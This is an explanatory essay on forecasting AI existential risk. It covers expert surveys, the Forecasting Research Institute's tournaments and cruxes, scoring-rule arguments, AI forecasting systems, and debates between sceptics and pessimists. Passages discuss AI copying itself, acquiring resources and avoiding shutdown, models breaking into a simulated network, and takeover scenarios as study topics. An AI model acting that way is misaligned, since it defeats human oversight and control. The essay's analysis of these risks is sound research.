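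Surveys of AI researchers usually involve no debate and no reward for accuracy. In the best known, from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the researchers who replied may not be typical of those invited. Individual estimates vary even more. Toby Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, a category that includes some disasters short of extinction. Fodor put the chance of extinction by the same year at 0.0005%.

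### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
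|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they overestimated progress, so they weren't simply biased against new technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

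Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

FRI had hoped the short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but forecasters' accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk. Karger had expected an unclear result, partly because people who disagreed sharply about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence for their higher estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would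 improve, but they had put the risk of extinction at only 1% even when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070.

The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. FRI defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast for the year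 was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046, but FRI used a different definition then.

The experts and superforecasters both now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they did in the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters changed their minds more. About 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters also expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

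Even this panel struggles to forecast AI over short periods. FRI asked the experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed in May.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but they think governments should ignore its estimates of extinction. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, they say, everyone would ask for their evidence. They think evidence is at least as necessary when a government restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief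 that reasonable people can reject.

A forecast can be based on how often similar events have happened, but Narayanan and Kapoor find no usable reference class for human extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the difference from other forecasts is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, has pointed out that Greece's possible exit from the euro had no precedent either, but still resembled other failed negotiations and broken agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction by AI is much further from anything that has happened before.

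No one understands AI development well enough to deduce the probability of catastrophe from theory, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact. Some researchers have estimated when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, their estimates don't measure how likely people are to keep control of it.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally freeze everyone. They also suspect that the forecasters are not a neutral sample. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. If most participants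 share a bias, the median forecast will be biased too.

### Two forecasters who are hard to tell apart

A forecaster who can't fully explain her estimate might still ask people to trust it because of her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

Their argument depends on how scoring rules work. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the answer is known. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave the Olympiad result 8.6% scores ln 0.086, or −2.45, and someone who gave it 2.3% scores −3.77. A forecaster who gave it 100% would get the best possible score, 0, and one who gave it 0% would score minus infinity.

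Suppose two forecasters, F and G, answer a huge number of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. F is clearly the better forecaster, since G would give 1% even to a one-in-a-million danger.

Suppose an event has a true probability of one in 1,000, and F forecasts 0.1% while G forecasts 1%. If it doesn't happen, F scores −0.001 and G scores −0.010, so F gains 0.009 on G. If it does happen, F scores −6.91 and G scores −4.61, so F loses 2.30 to G. On average, F gains 0.999 × 0.009 − 0.001 × 2.30, or about 0.007.

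F and G give different answers only on questions about events with a probability below 1%, which make up one question in a hundred. F's average gain on those questions is at most about 0.01, so its average advantage over all the questions is at most about 0.0001.

Luck has a much bigger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that scores have a variance of about 0.1, so a single score typically differs from the average by about 0.3. Over *N* questions, luck typically changes a forecaster's average score by about 0.3/√*N*. After a million questions this is 0.0003, still three times F's advantage. After a hundred million it is 0.00003, about a third of F's advantage and small enough for the lead to show. Distinguishing F from G would take about a trillion questions under the Brier score, another common rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result.

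These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would be about events rarer than 1%, and a researcher could ask only those. Larger errors would be easier to detect. If someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

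Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimates "empirically undetectable". Karger and his colleagues have begun to study how people forecast improbable events, using questions with known answers. This could show who is good at estimating risks with long records, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Because there are no such records for extinction by AI, the results would be much weaker evidence of skill at estimating that risk.

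Narayanan and Kapoor also think the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because it penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1%, but she can expect the best score if she reports the average, which is 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people would call her true belief. But she should use 3.4% if she had to insure against the event, so she is not misled by following the rule.

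### What the numbers are still good for

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament at FRI and later joined the forecasting website Metaculus, defends putting probabilities on unique events. She argues that everyone in the dispute makes claims about the future, and that words like "unlikely" are too vague to show where people disagree.

Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the catastrophe risk to one in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in 1,000 already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times what the person says. Hickman seems to have made a slip, but it illustrates her point quite well. If she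 had written only that the person thought the risk was tiny and would worry more after an attack, nobody could have noticed the inconsistency.

Hickman also values forecasts because they change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this, since they object to forecasts of extinction, not of wars. In the Ukraine case, new evidence arrived each week and the outcome was known within three months. The example is therefore good evidence for forecasting in general, but not for any particular p(doom).

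Others use the estimates to test how much a decision depends on them. Karger describes a study in which the economist Matt Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress does more good than harm. Its results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk or the experts'. Karger advises trying both sets of estimates. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't matter much which group is right, but nobody should be confident in a conclusion that changes.

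The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, which resembles Alexander's reply to Cowen, is that unreliable estimates don't justify confidence in safety either. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. As a reader commented under their essay, that is also a prediction about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also hint at a number of their own when they say that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which would put an optimist's estimate at around 0.015%. Nobody has a reference class or a theory to support that figure either.

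They reply that the people who want to restrict others' freedom are the ones who must justify their numbers. This is a reasonable view about who should have to justify a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, and someone who thinks the state's first duty is to protect its citizens could put the burden of proof on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked why governments shouldn't also choose policies that are worthwhile if the risk is high.

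Another reader pointed out that an estimate of risk can be low because the forecaster expects people to act. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, a forecaster might put the chance of disaster close to zero because she was sure engineers would deflect it. It would be absurd to cancel the deflection mission because of her estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38% likewise depends on what they expected governments and companies to do about AI. A government choosing a policy needs estimates of the risk both with and without it.

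### AI forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their reason was irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance and that no amount of intelligence can remove.

If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything anyone could know today, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), where lower is better. Someone who says 60% averages 0.22. If good human forecasters are usually about this close to the best possible answer, even a superintelligence could improve on them only slightly. In chess, by contrast, a player can improve far beyond the human level.

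In a discussion of when AI would match top human forecasters, the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10–15 years and Tyler Cowen 1–2, according to *How well can large language models predict the future* from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that on FRI's test of AI forecasters in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model 0.101 (lower is better).

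Alexander reviewed the evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in the summer of 2026. The best AI forecasters combine an ordinary model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, with a program that guides it through lengthy research. He asked one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three estimates are close, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right.

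Metaculus provides a better test by letting people and AI systems compete on the same questions. In its spring 2026 tournament, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and Preseen's system came third. Luck matters a lot with so few questions. Partway through the summer tournament, Preseen's system was 40th, although two other AI systems and two humans from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Metaculus users gave an AI system a 15% chance of winning that summer and a 95% chance of winning one of these tournaments before 2030.

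Alexander concluded that the best human and AI forecasters were too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead in everything else. One developer told him that his own system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. This is weaker evidence of judgment than it sounds, because an AI can search hundreds of small markets for mistakes that no human has had time to correct.

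Models without special research programs do less well. A bot that Metaculus built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring tournament, but many of those people answered only a few questions. It also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a summary of one FRI survey had made superforecasters sound more impressed by AI than they were. The company has a commercial interest in how AI compares with superforecasters, as do the firms selling AI forecasts.

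As of July 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still held, but only barely. AI had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but had not clearly passed them. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, says he has found no decisive argument against it. On Metaculus's scale, the best systems scored about 31 points and the top professionals about 36. AI was gaining 0.9 points a month, a rate that would close the gap around the end of 2026. If AI then stopped improving, that would support the idea that humans are already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If it kept improving, Alexander thinks people should expect AI to pass humans in other skills too, such as persuasion and research. He expects to have a fairly good idea of the answer by mid-2027 and a decisive answer a year later.

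### From next year to the next century

An AI that forecast next year's elections better than any human would still not have shown that it could forecast extinction. Developers can test a system on thousands of questions about elections, prices and wars, see where it went wrong and improve it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, publishes predictions of political events by three AI systems, some of them next to experts' answers, and readers can check each prediction as the events happen. But developers have no completed cases of a civilisation building superintelligence to test a system on.

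Forecasting habits that work over one year can also fail over a century. In FRI's check, the assumption that nothing would change beat most individual forecasters, because most things don't change much over two or three years. Suppose an event that would transform the world has a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who predicts every January that it won't happen will be right 98% of the time, but the chance that it happens at least once in 75 years is 78%.

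Long-range forecasts also depend on causes that people don't understand well even in hindsight. Karger points out that thousands of economists still disagree about why some countries grew rich, and that nobody is sure how much the internet has added to economic growth. A forecast of AI's outcome by 2100 has to cover technology, politics and the economy, and errors in one can affect the others.

When the AI forecasting systems FutureSearch and Preseen gave very low odds to a treaty Alexander hopes for, he decided the question was probably outside what they were good at. He had a fair reason, because AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have, as they did in the tournament. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

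## Organised attempts to settle the disagreement

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the two sides still disagreed because they had never properly engaged with each other. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, and some had perhaps never encountered the arguments about AI. In April and May 2023, FRI therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone, using adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024, and a version later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

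### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were "concerned" researchers, most of whom worked on AI safety or knew the field well, and FRI expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of these researchers.

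The two groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count.

Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical concerned participant.

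The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the discussions caused only some of this change. Three of the six said they were reassured by how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

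Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the remaining disagreement. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists were similar. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and distrust untested theories. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' account of the other side left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This argument mirrors the sceptics' own claim that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and Harms used it against the same kind of multiplication of probabilities. The sceptics may therefore have understood the concerned group less well than the survey suggests.

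Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to change minds more often. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had run studies together and learned when each side's theory held, but nobody could run a study of outcomes in 2100.

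### What makes a crux informative

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and developed four questions that took about an hour each. Nearly all the questions will have answers by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

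The researchers scored each question by its "value of information", which is how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it didn't, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

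The measure uses the logarithmic scoring rule. Alice's expected score on the catastrophe question is −0.500 today. It would be −0.490 if she could learn the answer to the crux before forecasting, and 0 if she could learn whether the catastrophe would happen. Learning the answer to the crux is therefore worth about 2% as much to her as learning the outcome, which made the crux one of the project's better questions.

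A question scores well only if the event is both reasonably likely and able to change the forecast. If AI caused two incidents by 2030 that killed large and growing numbers of people, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question scored poorly. Some popular topics had no value for the median member of either group, such as whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

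Even a striking advance in AI may not change anyone's mind about the long run. One of the candidate cruxes was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%. AI has since done so. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In 2023 the participants had said what they would think if AI managed this. Their median estimates were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as the two groups' estimates at the end of the project.

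For each side, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Relying on others in this way can be sensible when they follow the evidence more closely. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say that their estimates had halved. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast whatever the alignment researchers said, so of all the questions due by 2030, the one about the researchers was expected to widen the gap most.

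### The best crux

The question that did most to narrow the gap was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways of copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and for 49 of the 121 pairs this was the question that would reduce their disagreement most.

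They illustrate its value with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Evaluators find all three abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael begin 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to about 30 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If they don't, it shrinks to about 19. The researchers combine the two forecasts of this crux into a compromise probability of 22.2%, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Their own logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, which would bring the gap to 21.48 points.

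Even this small reduction occurs only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the crux is. If Yael uses her own 31.5%, she should still expect a gap of 22.7 points in 2030, because if she expected to be less worried by then, she should already be less worried today.

By December 2026, with four years left, published tests had covered only parts of the question. That month the UK AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. An AI would need this kind of skill to copy itself onto other people's computers. But the network had no active defenders, so the test didn't show whether the models could survive an attempt to shut them down.

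The condition about shutdown is also vague. An AI might meet it by renting space from several cloud companies, so that if one company shut down its copies, others would keep running. Or it might have to break into secure data centres and hide there, which is far harder. The sceptics' 1% estimate that the condition would be met now looks too low, at least for the easier version. But even if it is met, the median participants on the two sides expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 25%, still 24 points apart.

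### Conditional trees

Better questions might narrow the disagreement further. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find some by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023.

A conditional tree is a diagram of how a forecast would change as events unfold. It starts with the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The first branch splits on whether some event happens by 2030, with a separate probability of extinction for each outcome. Later branches can do the same with events by 2050 or 2070. Interviewees had to suggest events that would greatly change their forecasts and that they thought at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

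The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

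The best question from the websites was worth 0.28% as much as a crystal ball. The best question for 2030 from the interviews was worth 3.55%. It asked whether AI systems would take certain kinds of power over a country's people, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of them for over a year or keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The best question overall, at 6.34%, asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 without an effective human response.

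The comparison was a little unfair to the websites, because their users choose questions for all sorts of reasons. There were also only eight forecasters, all sceptical about extinction by AI. The experts cared more about whether anyone had aligned an advanced system, while the superforecasters cared more about visible harm. If sceptics learn most from a disaster that people have already failed to handle, the evidence that would change their minds may come too late to help much.

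A single question can't be expected to change a very low estimate much. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% would contradict herself if she saw more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Several surprises together might change her estimate more, but FRI did not ask participants in the adversarial collaboration how they would respond to combinations of events.

### Agreement about a thousand years

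The two groups in the adversarial collaboration were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
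| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The very bad outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the population to misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Someone who gives such outcomes a 30% chance is hardly an optimist about the long run. The sceptics mostly thought the danger would come after 2100 and would be less likely to kill everyone. FRI changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

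The dates in the last row are 405 years apart, although both groups expected very capable AI this century. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need physical abilities to do severe harm, and that even a very capable AI would leave many tasks that only people could do. The question covered good futures as well as bad ones, since people might hand over power to AI willingly. Many participants on both sides stressed their uncertainty. Nobody has a record of forecasting over centuries, so the similar figures of 30% and 40% show only that the two groups had similar opinions.

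Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, an argument similar to Alexander's comparison with successor species. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 that someone had solved it in theory, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at only 2%, while the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

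Readers of the summary disagreed about what this difference meant. One suggested that it came from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people chosen for their accuracy is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. This is reasonable to a degree, but those people earned their record by forecasting events a year or two ahead, and the superforecasters in the tournament had badly underestimated AI progress even over that period.

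### Unfamiliarity, causes and values

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether the experts who worry least know less about the arguments about AI risk. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 people who replied, about 10%, reported how well they knew certain technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

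The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would come to seek its own survival. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It means that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

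Field found that people who knew AI safety terms worried more, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The evidence for this is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in that subject. The short text that participants read had no clear effect on their views. The sceptics in FRI's project spent about 80 hours on the subject, and their views barely changed either.

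In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which is known for long interviews with scientists and technology executives. They used language models to separate guests' arguments into conclusions and supporting premises, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no objection to 196.

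The researchers found 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 of them about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. In the contradictory pairs, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The next table compares the roots with the premises the speakers used.

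| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, are a good example. They agree about the present state of AI, and both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

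This fits the result of FRI's project and suggests that research on how AI behaves could narrow the dispute. But guests on one podcast may not be typical, and the study covers only the reasons they gave. Koçak and colleagues used the models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, including many about values, but these are only guesses. Values may also matter when people agree on the risk. Two people who both put it at 5% and both dread extinction could still disagree about whether a cure for cancer was worth that risk.

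Pessimists on the podcast did use longer arguments, as FRI's sceptics had complained, but the difference was small. Across all the AI topics, a pessimistic conclusion rested on an average of 5.85 premises and an optimistic one on 5.47.

### Two days in search of a near-term dispute

In April 2025 two very different accounts of the future appeared. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The other, "AI as Normal Technology", is by Narayanan and Kapoor. That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

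Carlini then drafted a statement of the views the two camps shared, which became Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both camps agreed that alignment was unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that companies should be open about their safety measures. They also thought it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret.

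Part of their agreement depended on their definition of "strong AGI" as AI that could do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps accepted that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. This left open how likely it was to arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimate for its arrival was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers could not build it in a laboratory and would have to learn slowly from using AI in the real world.

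By late 2026, some of their shared expectations for the period up to 2029 had held up better than others:

- **Tests of ability.** They thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. AI is on course to do so, and METR has already had to find harder tasks.
- **Everyday reliability.** They would not have been surprised if AI still failed at simple jobs, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. Google researchers gave 18 models questions that people find easy, in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026). The best five got 96–98% right on a single try, but only 86% on average when they had to answer correctly every time, including on slightly altered versions.
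- **New science.** They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics this was wrong within about a year, as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows.
- **Independent work.** They thought that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and could not work alone for long periods. This looks doubtful now that models can complete tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, though people still supervise AI research at Anthropic.
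- **Strong AGI.** They thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Nobody has built it yet, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In their view, progress speeds up dramatically once AI automates AI research, so it is hard to see how they could still expect the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025.

The two camps agreed on some of these points and were both wrong. Their agreement also mattered less for the long run than it seemed to, because someone who expected AI to book flights badly in 2029 could believe that superintelligence would follow within a few years or not for half a century. FRI's two groups showed the same pattern. The median concerned participant gave 65% to a question about AI's progress in coding by 2030 and the median sceptic gave 70%, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed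 by a factor of more than 100.

Asterisk reports that the group hoped to develop measurements that could show which future was coming before it arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it builds better versions of itself. That could happen within a few years and would show a good deal about how fast AI will change the world, but it would not settle whether the change will be good. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize that AI could replace human labour entirely, but the two sides expect opposite outcomes.

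## How both camps read the behaviour of existing AI systems

In a November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize call the theory of the pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares "functionally unfalsifiable", because it makes definite predictions about superintelligence but none that anyone could check on earlier systems. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that has already passed some tests on existing AI.

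Barnett and colleagues think the pessimists' view has failed its most natural test, which is how AI systems behave in situations that never came up in training. Users constantly put them in such situations and give them new tools, yet people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about alignment long before modern language models existed, and did not predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly. When such systems appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their theory had always allowed for them. Barnett and colleagues compare this to theology and contrast it with belief in a flat Earth, which they consider false but at least based on something people can see.

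Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their theory predicts that present systems will plot. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they guess that in mid-2025 it didn't quite make sense to speak of a model's preferences, because models were only just starting to behave as if they wanted things. They also expect models to be pleasant in ordinary use, since companies train them to be. This answers the point about plots, but if models had hardly any preferences in 2025, we can't learn much about those preferences from their misbehaviour that year either.

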